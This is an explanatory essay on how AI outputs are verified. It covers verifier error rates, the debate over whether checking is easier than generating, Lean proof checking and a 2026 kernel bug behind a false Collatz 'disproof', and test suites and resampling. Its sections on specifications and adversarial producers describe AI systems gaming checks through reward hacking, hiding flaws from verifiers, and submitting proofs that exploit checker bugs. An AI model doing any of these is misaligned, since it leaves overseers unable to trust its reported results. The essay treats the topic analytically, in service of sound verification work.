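# Verifying AI Outputs, and Whether Verification Keeps Pace with Capability

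## What it means to verify an AI output

Verifying an AI output means finding out whether it is right before anyone relies on it. The output may be a proof, a computer program, a summary of case law or a research report. The check may be a second program, a set of tests, another AI model, or a person who reads the output through. AI systems now produce such work much faster than people can read it, and a wrong answer from a language model (a program that has learned from large amounts of text to write text and code) often looks as fluent as a right one. Users therefore need a method for telling reliable outputs from unreliable ones, and they need to know how far to trust that method.

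Computer scientists worked on a version of this problem in the mid-1980s, when Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan pioneered program checking. *A (de)constructive approach to program checking* (2008) describes the method as considering whether a program is correct one input at a time. For example, checking a calculator's answer to 17 times 24 is much quicker than proving that it multiplies every pair of numbers correctly, but the check doesn't show whether its next answer will be right.

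The same choice exists for AI. An evaluator can test a system on many tasks, or examine how its developer trained it, and try to conclude something about everything it will produce. Or a user can check a single output. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026), which models the costs of automating work and of verifying it, argues that people can often use an AI agent safely without understanding how it works, provided they can verify what it produced. That is a demanding condition. The paper's own examples of checking that came too late include thalidomide, which chemists synthesised before biologists could establish its long-term side effects.

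### Correct, and correct according to what

A *verifier* is anything that accepts or rejects an output, such as a proof checker, a test suite, an AI model or a person. It checks the output against a *specification*, which states what a correct output must satisfy, but specifications leave requirements out. Suppose a programmer tests a program meant to sort lists of numbers by checking only that each number in the result is at least as large as the one before it. A program that always returns an empty list passes, as does one that always returns 1, 2, 3. Both meet the specification without sorting anything, because it doesn't require the result to contain exactly the numbers in the input. An output that passes this way *games* the check. When a model learns to game checks because training rewards whatever passes, researchers call it *reward hacking*.

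The gap between the specification and the intention remains even in the strictest kind of checking, where a computer goes through a mathematical proof step by step. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of verifier errors, points out that such a checker certifies only that the proof establishes the formal statement. It does not check whether the formal statement expresses the intended problem.

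*Ground truth* is whether an output is actually right, established independently of the verifier. Nobody can measure how good a verifier is without it, and it can be hard to obtain. Several of the studies that Gupta and Joshi reviewed found wrong reference answers in well-known datasets. On some questions competent people disagree, and *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) proves that no deterministic verifier, meaning one that always gives the same verdict on the same answer, can then be perfectly accurate. If two reasonable people want different answers to the same question, any fixed verdict goes against one of them. A verifier for essays or policy proposals can at best match the standard of a particular person or group.

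Where there is a ground truth, a verifier can make two kinds of error, rejecting correct outputs and accepting wrong ones, so it takes two numbers to describe its accuracy. The *true acceptance rate*, *t*, is the share of correct outputs that the verifier accepts. The *false acceptance rate*, *f*, is the share of wrong outputs that it accepts. (Many papers call these the true positive rate and the false positive rate.) Neither rate means much alone, since a verifier that rejects everything has a perfect *f* of zero. *VerifierBench* (2026) tested checking programs that 19 AI models had written to grade the work of AI agents. Depending on the model, the checkers rejected 79% to 96% of invalid solutions but accepted only 21% to 70% of valid ones. On one group of tasks, the checkers written by GPT-5.6-sol rejected every attempt to fool them, but they also rejected 77% of valid solutions.

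### Why some work is easier to check than to do

Checking an answer can take much less work than producing it, about the same amount, or far more. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, a 2025 essay by the AI researcher Jason Wei, gives examples of each. A Sudoku puzzle may take an hour of trial and error to solve, but anyone can confirm a finished grid in a minute by checking the rows, columns and boxes. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as computing it, because the obvious method is to do the addition again. Anybody can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a few seconds, but finding out whether it benefits the general population would take years.

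Measurements on language models roughly follow this pattern. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 models as both solvers and checkers on nine sets of tasks. Checking improved results most on Sudoku, logic puzzles and school mathematics. It helped less with factual recall, where a model needs much the same knowledge to judge an answer as to give one. A model's *generation-verification gap* is the difference between how well it judges answers to a task and how well it produces them, and on this evidence the gap depends heavily on the task. For web research, *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) reports that on most difficult search tasks, confirming a candidate answer takes fewer tool calls than finding one, and that the difference widens as the tasks get harder.

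People can also make a task easier to check by preparing for it. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark, and a good set of test cases spares a reviewer from reading code line by line. Somebody still has to write the key or the tests and get them right, but one key can then be used to check thousands of answers.

Wei's main interest is in what this means for training. In reinforcement learning a model attempts a task many times, a score tells the training process which attempts were good, and the process makes similar attempts more likely. A verifier can supply the score. Hence what Wei calls *verifier's law*: the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and AI will eventually solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He lists five properties that make a task suitable:

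1. People agree on what a good solution is.
2. A check takes seconds.
3. Many checks can run at the same time.
4. The verdict follows the real quality of the solution closely.
5. The check can rank solutions from worse to better, instead of only sorting right from wrong.

As evidence, he observes that AI has solved most of the benchmarks researchers have proposed, and that most of these are easy to verify. This is only suggestive because, as he also says, a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular, so there are few hard-to-verify benchmarks to compare with. The "every task" half of the law also depends on the fifth property more than its wording implies. A login page checks a password instantly, but the result doesn't show how close a wrong guess came, so a model could guess for a very long time without learning anything. The law is plausible as a description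 of where progress comes fastest. If it holds, training works best where checking was already easy, which is awkward for anyone who has to check the results.

### Whether checking is easier in general

John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend), thinks people generalize far too much from examples like Sudoku. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, a post on the forum LessWrong, he traces the intuition that checking is easier than solving to a class of problems called NP. Roughly, these are the problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most experts believe that some of them are very hard to solve. But NP includes only problems with easy checks, so it can't show that checking is easier than solving in general.

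His counterexample is the task of writing a program that halts, meaning one that eventually finishes running. This is easy, since a program that prints a word and stops is enough. But Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can correctly determine, for every program, whether it halts. So a beginner can produce a correct output for this task even though no general verifier for it can exist.

The main objection in the comments is that the mathematics, though correct, probably doesn't describe anyone's situation. Someone who orders a program that halts doesn't have to judge every possible program. If the one they receive is too tangled to follow, they can reject it and ask for another, and a willing seller can supply one because obviously halting programs are easy to write. Other commenters add that the buyer can demand a proof along with the program, since checking whether a given text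 proves that a program computes a certain function is routine, even though deciding whether a program computes that function is impossible in general. In another example from the thread, anyone with two large primes can multiply them, but a stranger who sees only the product will struggle to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors. The difficulty goes away once the producer hands over the primes. *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, by Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato, formalizes the common belief that discovering true statements about a program is harder than checking statements that somebody else has supplied.

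Wentworth is right that checking has no built-in advantage when the verifier must evaluate whatever is submitted, but as the reply points out, a buyer who can set terms often gets the advantage back. However, a buyer who rejects everything unclear will also reject some good work, which lowers *t*, and will get nothing on problems where nobody knows how to write a clear solution.

The central question in the exchange is what happens when a producer tries to get a bad output accepted. A buyer who sends back whatever looks unclear is still exposed to bad outputs that look fine, and a dishonest producer searches for those. The producer can put all its effort into a single hidden flaw, while the checker has to cover everything. The reply is that claims about flaws can also be checked. Finding a security hole in a large program is hard, but once someone points it out, confirming it is usually easy,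 and as a last resort one can attack the program and see if the attack works. That seems correct for flaws that somebody finds, but as another commenter objected, it helps much less with what a buyer most wants to verify, that no flaws are left. Wentworth adds that nobody would know about deceptions good enough to fool everybody, so the scarcity of known cases is weak evidence that they are rare. His opponent answers that one can still look at how common it is for problems to take ten or a hundred hours to notice, though neither of them had such a count.

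Training that rewards accepted outputs pushes an AI model toward whatever the verifier accepts, including mistakes it fails to catch. The resulting outputs can resemble the work of an adversary even if the model has no intention to deceive.

Wentworth's 2024 follow-up, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, uses examples from shopping rather than algorithms to explain his disagreement with Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who, on Wentworth's account, expects people to delegate much of the work of alignment to AI because checking solutions is generally easy. Wentworth believes that most goods in his house are bad in ways he never noticed, and that he could not write down what would make a refrigerator the best one for him. He also argues that if he outsourced part of an app, stating exactly what he wanted in a formal language would be at least as much work as writing the code.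 The problem in these cases is the specification, because no verifier can check for a property that the buyer has not stated. One commenter responded that buyers still do far better by relying on other people's products than by making their own. That is surely true of refrigerators, but whether it is also true of delegating alignment to AI depends on how much harm an unnoticed defect can do.

The disagreement is strongest about research. Jan Leike, another alignment researcher, claims in a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, that academic research, including alignment research, is easier to evaluate than to produce. He acknowledges exceptions to this pattern in other areas, such as encryption, where encrypting a message is much easier than breaking the encryption. Wei, though optimistic, puts many scientific hypotheses in the same group as the diet.

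### What an accepted output is worth

Suppose now that a verifier exists and someone has measured its *t* and *f*. A user still wants a different number: of the outputs that the verifier accepts, how many are correct? This depends on the outputs as well as on the verifier. If *p* is the share of outputs that are correct before any checking, then

share of accepted outputs that are correct = *pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

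The numerator counts correct outputs that pass, and the denominator counts all outputs that pass. For example, a verifier with *t* = 0.95 and *f* = 0.20 might check 1,000 outputs from a model that is right 90% of the time, then 1,000 outputs on harder work, where the model is right 50% of the time.

| Of 1,000 outputs | *p* = 0.9 | *p* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before checking | 900 | 500 |
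| Correct and accepted | 855 | 475 |
| Wrong and accepted | 20 | 100 |
| All accepted | 875 | 575 |
| Share of accepted that are correct | 97.7% | 82.6% |

The verifier is the same in both columns, but about one in 44 accepted outputs is wrong in the first and more than one in six in the second. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) expresses the same formula in terms of odds. Passing one check multiplies the odds that an output is correct by *t*/*f*, here 0.95/0.20, or 4.75. Odds of 9 to 1 become about 43 to 1, and even odds become 4.75 to 1. For 97.7% of accepted outputs to be correct on the harder work too, the verifier's *f* would have to fall from 20% to about 2%.

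Lu and colleagues measure verifier gain, the share of accepted outputs that are correct minus the share of all outputs that are correct. The gain is 32.6 percentage points on harder tasks, compared with 7.7 on easier ones, even though a smaller share of the accepted outputs is correct on the harder tasks.

The reliability of a verifier's rejections also depends on how common errors are, and when errors are rare, most rejections can be wrong. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested tools that look for invented references in academic papers. If about 2% of references are fabricated, which the paper describes as realistic for a publication venue, then even the best independent verifier is right only about 16% of the time when it flags one.

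The formula assumes that the verifier's mistakes are independent of the producer's, which is often false. Lu and colleagues found that models accept more wrong answers when these resemble the answers they would have given themselves. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, therefore treats the chance of false acceptance as varying from one error to the next, and cites evidence that stronger models make errors that are harder to detect. Suppose a model improves from *p* = 0.5 to *p* = 0.9, and its remaining errors are subtle enough to raise *f* from 0.20 to 0.60. Then 93.4% of accepted outputs are correct, a higher share than before the improvement. But a user who still relied on the old value of *f* would expect the verifier to accept 20 wrong outputs for every thousand produced, when it would accept 60.

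## Proofs checked by computer

A *proof assistant* is a program in which people or AI systems write mathematics in a formal language. It checks every step against fixed rules of logic, so its false acceptance rate hardly depends on how subtle the errors are. A missing case on page 300 of a proof breaks those rules just as an obvious mistake on page 1 does.

Some mathematicians turned to these programs when proofs became too long for people to check. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres. The proof consisted of about 250 pages and three gigabytes of computation. After years of work, the referees reportedly said they were "99% certain" of the proof but couldn't check all the computations. Hales started a project to formalize the entire proof, and the project finished in 2014. According to Fukui (2026), in *The Referee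 Was Right, and So Was Lean*, a history of how mathematicians have accepted proofs, this was the first time a machine certified a proof that referees could not.

### Statement, proof and kernel

OpenAI, Anthropic and others have published AI-written proofs in Lean, a proof assistant that Leonardo de Moura began developing in 2013. Lean treats a statement as a type, meaning a category of data, and a proof as an object of that type. To check a proof, Lean confirms that the object has the right type, much as other programming tools check that a program doesn't use text where it needs a number.

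People rarely write these objects out in full. They give commands called tactics, such as one that simplifies an equation, and each tactic searches for a piece of the proof. An AI model can supply the tactics or the whole proof. A small program called the *kernel* then checks every inference in the finished object and rejects the object if any inference is invalid. Lecture notes from MIT describe everything outside the kernel, including code from language models, as untrusted search.

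The kernel's rules rest on a few axioms, and most proofs use at most three standard ones. Logicians already knew that Lean's logic is consistent exactly when a slightly extended version of standard set theory is. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) proves the stronger result that the two systems have the same theorems about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. A mathematician who accepts the extended set theory therefore has no extra reason to distrust Lean's logic on such questions.

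A reader of a checked result can skip the proof, but still has to trust the formal statement, the kernel and the build (the process that compiles the code and runs the checks). How much care this takes depends on who wrote the proof. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are meant to mislead the user or exploit bugs. It puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious group.

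### Four questions about a checked proof

In November 2026 the mathematician Kevin Buzzard set out what someone should ask before believing that a result is correct because Lean checked it. His post, the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), has four questions:

1. Does the formal statement match the informal claim?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove the theorem as stated?
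4. Does the code exploit a bug in the kernel?

His example for the first question is a short attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean:

for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, if *n* ≥ 3 then *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ ≠ *c*ⁿ

This statement looks right and compiles, but it is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The theorem needs *a*, *b* and *c* to be positive. Anyone who tried to prove the statement as written would get stuck, since no valid proof exists. But an AI system told to prove or disprove it could "disprove" Fermat's Last Theorem in one line, and the kernel would correctly accept the proof. A mistake that makes a hard statement easy to prove is even more dangerous, because the result looks like success.

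A Lean expert can spot the zero in seconds, but many statements are much longer. One proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on over 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib, Lean's expert-checked mathematics library. The company Axiom has published a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The file containing its statement imports over 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, an AI-built library in which AIs review the code using a human-written rubric. Around 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that matter. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions for the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases that belong to no general family.

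He considers the proof itself by far the strongest evidence that this statement is right. If a definition described the wrong group, the list would probably omit a real one, and the statement would then be false and impossible to prove. But a proof wouldn't reveal a definition so loose that it let in every group.

Even when the formal statement is correct, the accompanying paper can also remain unchecked. An AI that translates a written proof into Lean succeeds once Lean accepts its output, even if the argument has changed. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, does not correspond to the written proof. They also prove that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is, in general, harder than deciding whether programs halt. No automatic translator can therefore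 be perfect for every text, but an expert can still read a particular statement. For example, a Lean proof about the Riemann zeta function in OpenAI's October release has a nine-line statement that uses Mathlib's own definition.

Very large proofs can be difficult to compile. When Anthropic formalized a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, it asked Buzzard to look at the 13 million lines of code that its model Claude had generated. He put the code in a sandbox, since unknown code could delete his files, and quickly ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he couldn't vouch for anything until he saw the code compile, so the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the code compiled on that.

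Lean code that compiles may still not prove what it seems to. It can redefine a symbol, add a convenient axiom or contain the keyword `sorry`, which stands in for a missing proof. To guard against this, the statement is put in a separate file that imports only trusted definitions. A tool called `comparator` then checks that the proof establishes exactly this statement from permitted axioms. *A Domain-Specific Harness for End-to-End Automation of Optimization Research* (2026) used this method for fourteen theorems and nearly 8,000 lines of Lean, and the comparison took under two minutes.

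The list of axioms can expose a false proof even when Lean's editor shows check marks next to it. In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, the security firm Trail of Bits reports finding a function for cutting up text whose compiled version disagreed with its logical definition. Given an extremely large position, the definition returned an empty string and the compiled code returned the whole text. The firm used that contradiction to derive Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. The proof ran compiled code, which meant a reader had to trust the compiler too, and an extra axiom in the list revealed this.

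Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* applied the four questions to a small sample of 26 Lean files behind a website that an AI model writes. Six kernels accepted all 26 files, but two no longer compiled under the newest version of Lean, and thirteen statements on the site claimed more than the files proved.

### The kernel bug of July 2026

The last of Buzzard's questions had become urgent that summer. The Collatz conjecture says that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add one when it is odd. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof", produced with AI assistance, and the Lean kernel accepted it. So did nanoda, a checker that another programmer had written independently in a different language.

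De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the disproof exploited the kernel's handling of data types nested inside other data types. To process these, the kernel creates auxiliary types. If a parameter didn't appear in the type's fields, it disappeared from the auxiliary type, and the kernel never properly checked the expression supplied for it. An invalid expression there was enough to derive a contradiction, from which every statement follows. Lean's ordinary front end would have caught the expression, but the code sent the declaration straight to the kernel. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. De Moura's team had a fix an hour later.

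Nanoda did check that spot, but an unrelated bug let the expression through. Nanoda's developers had fixed that bug a week before the Lean report, so only users with an outdated copy were exposed. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda bug report.

In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), Lawrence Paulson, who has long worked on the rival proof assistant Isabelle, says he knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that got past a proof assistant's kernel. He compares storing full proofs for a second checker to towing a spare car that breaks down when the first one does. He argues that the real problem is that Lean's kernel does too much. Other systems build recursive data types outside the kernel from a few simple axioms, so a mistake there cannot produce a contradiction.

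His criticism of the design still stands, but his observation about checkers was out of date within days. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used an AI specialized in cybersecurity to find more mistakes in the kernel, and de Moura reported on 1 August that nanoda caught all of them. Later that month, nanoda caught two more exploits but accepted a bogus proof, according to the release notes in the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026). A second checker thus blocks many attacks, but different programmers can make the same mistake. Some checkers are also less independent than others. One called lean4lean had copied its treatment of data types from the official kernel, including the July bug.

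Once a kernel bug is fixed, anyone can recheck earlier proofs with the repaired kernel, so the bug does not permanently discredit them. In the security advisory *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, Brossard (2026) recommends this to organizations that use Lean proofs as evidence that critical software is safe. Since October, Lean has included four additional kernels and a command that runs a project through all of them. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) adds that the current method for using outside kernels doesn't scale to the largest developments, some of which exceed 50 million lines.

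It did cope with 17 million. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns where the zeta function equals zero and hence how regularly prime numbers occur. He published Lean code and a four-page note that did not contain the argument. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof and answered all four of Buzzard's questions. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two tools had confirmed that it proved Mathlib's own statement of the hypothesis, and several kernels had accepted it. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, documented one of these checks, in which all 175,187 modules compiled, the main theorems used only the three standard axioms, and nanoda checked the full proof in under 28 minutes.

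Experts had vetted that statement years earlier, and it had needed checking. According to Fukui, an early version depended on the value that Lean assigns to the zeta function at the one point where it is undefined. Nobody had chosen this value deliberately. If it had been zero, the formal hypothesis would have been false for that reason alone. Two mathematicians showed that the value is about −0.98, and the current statement excludes the point.

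### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Most AI-written mathematics has not been checked this way. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an internal model, reporting progress on 372 open problems out of about 4,000 that it had tried. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. The model spent about three hours on a typical result.

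The next day OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces all three withdrawals to one sign error, which invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two depended on. None of the three came with Lean code. Within four days, another 14 had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues call normal for frontier mathematics.

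Published figures for how much of the release Lean had checked range from 22% to 45%. One of them comes from DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, a polemic against the release. The counts measure different things:

| Source | Figure | What it counts | In relation to the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xena Project | around 45% | Papers with some Lean code | About 325 of 722 papers |
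| Xena Project | 290 | Theorems with Lean code | 40% of 722 |
| Xena Project | about 252 | Those whose code at least states the paper's main theorem | 35% of 722 |
| Leech and colleagues | 42% | Results with a complete Lean certificate | 303 papers, or 156 problems |
| DeMillo and Lipton | 162 | Papers verified in Lean | 22% of 722 papers, or 44% of 372 problems |

The last two rows nearly agree if both count problems. They probably do, because Leech and colleagues give their other percentages as shares of the 372 problems, although DeMillo and Lipton refer to papers. Buzzard's figures, 45% and 290, don't match exactly either. Additions to the repository, or several papers sharing code, might explain the difference.

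The 252 is Buzzard's 290 minus about 38 theorems whose code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, let alone prove it. OpenAI never claimed otherwise. In one case, the paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in the Lean code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. Buzzard calls this an impressive achievement. But someone who saw only that the paper came with Lean code would think the kernel had checked the conjecture.

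By mid-November nobody had systematically checked the whole release against the four questions, though Buzzard had no reason to expect failures. A paper's main theorem is proved if the code states and proves it. For the other papers, readers have to rely on the written argument.

### Left to Solve

The website Left to Solve invites anyone to point an AI agent at an open problem, and uses the proof checker Lean to determine whether the result counts. On 26 November 2026 it listed 57,410 open problems, of which 1,939 had a Lean statement. Agents had submitted 520 proofs that day, and Lean had accepted 357 (69%). In total, the site had 368 accepted proofs, mostly of known results, and it counted no open problem as solved.

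Five days later, the media reported 2,616 solved problems. Richard DeMillo objected in Number 10's *SP-03* (2026), a post on his blog, that someone still had to judge what thousands of the accepted proofs showed, and that many were already labeled as addressing the wrong question. He doesn't say how many had this label, so nobody can calculate an error rate from his post.

Even a small share of faulty statements can account for most of the announced solutions, because agents will succeed most often on problems that someone has accidentally made easy. Suppose that 2% of the site's 1,939 statements contain a slip like the zero in Fermat's Last Theorem, and that agents can prove all of these but only 1% of the correctly stated problems. They would then prove about 39 faulty statements and 19 correct ones. Two thirds of the announced solutions would be to the wrong problem, even if the kernel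 made no mistakes.

### DeMillo and Lipton's objection

DeMillo and Richard Lipton have doubted formal verification since 1979, when they and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem through a social process of reading, criticizing and reusing its proof. In their 2026 paper, DeMillo and Lipton apply the argument to AI. They object to the specification, argue that every checker would need another to check it, and doubt that proofs nobody can read are useful.

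DeMillo and Lipton illustrate the difficulty of specification with Euler's formula, which says that for solids with flat faces, vertices minus edges plus faces equals 2. Euler and his successors proved it without precisely defining such a solid. The formula fails for a picture frame, which has a hole through it, and mathematicians took about a century to find a definition that excluded all such cases. DeMillo and Lipton expect AI-written definitions to contain similar hidden flaws.

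Fukui accepts that the danger is real and proposes that experts publicly agree on a formal statement before anyone attempts the proof, as they did for the Riemann hypothesis. This is a good answer for famous problems, but most papers introduce their own definitions, and somebody has to check those afterwards. The Euler example is also evidence for computer checking as well as against it, because the faulty definition survived for decades among human readers, whereas a kernel would not have accepted a proof of Euler's formula for solids that include picture frames.

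DeMillo and Lipton go further and predict that the definitions for truly interesting theorems will never settle, so formal provers will always report failure. Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann hypothesis are now both counterexamples.

The regress objection is that whatever checks a proof must itself be checked. On this view, a mathematician who relies on a Lean proof must trust the AI model that generated the argument, the translation into Lean, the kernel, the compiler and the operating system. The objection draws on the work of computer scientist Ken Thompson, who showed in 1984 that the tools that compile code can compromise it even if someone has inspected it. And since anything can be proved from a contradiction, a single false lemma in a shared library could corrupt all later work.

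The kernel and the software beneath it belong on their list, as the Collatz episode showed, but the AI model does not, because the kernel checks the proof regardless of where it came from. Checking a proof with several kernels written in different languages makes an undetected error much less likely, but not impossible. Human scrutiny, the alternative DeMillo and Lipton prefer, can't guarantee correctness either.

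Their argument about usefulness is stronger. They say a machine-checked proof conveys one bit of information, whether it is verified, while mathematicians want ideas they can apply elsewhere. They challenge AI companies to pick one result and send someone to explain it at a mathematics meeting. Alpöge would have struggled to do that in November, since he wrote that he had not yet mastered the mathematics around his own proof.

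Others reply that formal proofs have uses beyond confirming that a theorem is true. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes how later projects can reuse definitions and lemmas from earlier ones, and quotes de Moura on how Lean lets people who have never met work together. A failed check can also be informative. Fukui, a psychiatrist, believed he had proved that no 3 × 3 magic square consists of nine different square numbers. A referee advised him to formalize the argument. Lean accepted the early cases but showed exactly which claim his sixty-page paper still had to prove for the general step. He had assumed that a polynomial that isn't the square of another polynomial never takes square values, but *t*² + 1 equals 1, which is a square, when *t* = 0.

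Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician, takes a middle position in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). He believes results that Lean has verified, but calls this essentially an appeal to authority and says he doesn't know a theorem is true until he has worked through it himself. That distinction matters a great deal to someone who wants to learn from a proof, but much less to someone who only needs to know whether the theorem holds.

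### How far the method reaches into software

Most people who use a program want it to work and don't need to learn anything from the proof. A proof about software needs a formal specification of what the program should do and a formal model of the system that runs it. Lean is a programming language as well as a proof assistant, so the program, the specification and the proof can all use the same language.

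One of Lean's new kernels, con-leche, is verified software written by AI. According to de Moura, Claude wrote it and proved it consistent under the heavy supervision of Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer. The proof establishes that con-leche can never accept a contradiction, provided that the underlying set theory is sound. This rules out programming mistakes of the kind behind the Collatz disproof. The verified program is still fast, executing about 30% fewer instructions than the official kernel and checking all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds. However, the proof does not cover the compiler. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into another language, Rust, and then proved that the translation follows the same algorithm, so an error would now have to get past two different compilers.

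Another approach avoids relying on the compiler by verifying the machine code itself. In October 2026 the security firm Zellic and its partner V12 published what they believe is the first machine-checked proof covering the entire run of an ordinary Linux program for x86 processors, the type in most PCs and servers. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, says frontier AI models did the work together with human experts. The proof includes the standard C library the program uses. The method should work for many languages and compilers, but it requires an accurate formal model of the x86 instruction set, which is notoriously complicated.

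AI has made the proofs much easier to write, but someone still has to decide what to prove. Con-leche's specification fits in a sentence because a proof checker does only one thing. Nobody can describe a good payroll system or web browser so briefly, and as Wentworth argued about outsourced apps, stating every requirement formally could take as much work as writing the code. Overconfidence has hurt the field before. According to DeMillo in Number 10, an independent review in the 1980s exposed gaps in the verification of SIFT, a NASA project, and the US defense research agency DARPA then stopped funding formal verification.

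The method is most practical for components that have a narrow job and whose failure would be serious. Brossard writes that certification standards call for formal or semiformal methods for products such as smart-card operating systems, cryptographic modules and aircraft software. The strictest level of one such standard requires a mathematical proof that the implementation matches its specification. Developers of other software can verify a critical part, such as the code that checks permissions, and test the rest.

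## Checking against tests and known answers

Most software comes with tests instead of a proof. A test runs the code on a chosen input and compares the result with the one the programmer expects, and a *test suite* is a collection of such tests. For questions with one definite answer, a short script can compare the submitted answer with the one stored in an *answer key*. Each check usually takes seconds and costs almost nothing, so AI developers use tests and answer keys to score their models, train them, and choose among many attempts at the same problem.

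SWE-bench Verified was for a long time the standard measure of how well AI models fix software. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the benchmark's 500 problems come from open-source projects, where someone reported each problem and a programmer later fixed it. The model gets the report and the old code and writes a fix, called a patch, without seeing the tests that will check it. The patch has to pass all of them. Some tests fail on the old code and pass only if the patch solves the problem. Others pass on the old code and should still pass afterwards, which guards against patches that break something else.

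Answer keys need more preparation when the answer is a formula, since people can write the same formula in many ways. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from theoretical physicists. They supplied values for the quantities in each problem so that the answers would be numbers, because an AI model judging whether two formulas were equivalent might have made mistakes. One problem, for example, is to calculate the rate at which hypothetical particles called axions turn into light inside a solid, for two particular axion masses.

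### What a pass leaves out

Suppose a programmer wants a function that determines whether a year is a leap year, and tests it on 2000, 2023 and 2024. A function that only checks whether the year is divisible by 4 passes all three tests, but it is wrong about 2100. Tests cover only the inputs somebody thought of. They also don't show whether the next programmer can understand the code, or whether this was the function the user needed.

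Checking against an answer key tests only the final answer, not the reasoning. A student who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes gets 1/4, which is correct. This does no harm if only the answer matters, but a student who trusts the method will wrongly conclude that 13/39 is 1/9. Chandra and colleagues graded only final answers, and contrast this with First Proof, a similar mathematics challenge in which people assess whole proofs.

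An answer key also requires that somebody already knows the answer. In *TheoPhysEval*, the best agent used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and solved 49 of the 50 problems at an average cost of under $3 each. But Chandra and colleagues report that autonomous agents have not made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics. They point out that physicists reach a calculation with a checkable answer only late in their work, after building a theory and choosing a question to answer with it.

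### Trying again until something passes

When a check takes little compute, a model can keep trying until an answer passes. This works well with a sound proof checker, because a wrong proof never passes and failed attempts use up only computing time. With an imperfect check, more attempts produce more accepted answers, but those answers are no more reliable.

Suppose a test suite accepts every correct program (*t* = 1) and 10% of wrong ones (*f* = 0.10). If 30% of a model's attempts are right, then out of 100 attempts, 30 correct programs and 7 wrong ones pass, so 81% of the accepted programs are correct. On a harder problem, where only 1% of attempts are right, one correct program passes along with about ten wrong ones, so only 9% of the accepted programs are correct. The model needs about three attempts on average to pass the tests on the easier problem and about nine on the harder one,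 but in both cases the user receives a program that passed every test.

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had models write at least 200 programs for each exercise in the HumanEval set and kept the ones that passed its tests. They then ran those programs on HumanEval+, which adds many hidden tests. The weaker a model was on a single attempt, the more of its passing programs failed the extra tests. Several models could not match one attempt by GPT-4o, a much stronger model, even with unlimited attempts.

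They also found that when a wrong program does harm, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if computing was free, and zero for some weak models. Easy problems tend to get a passing program early, so the problems still open after many attempts are mostly hard ones, where a pass is weaker evidence that the program is correct. In the example above, an accepted program on the easier problem is worth having as long as the harm from a bug is less than about four times the benefit of a correct program. On the harder problem, the harm would have to be less than a tenth as much.

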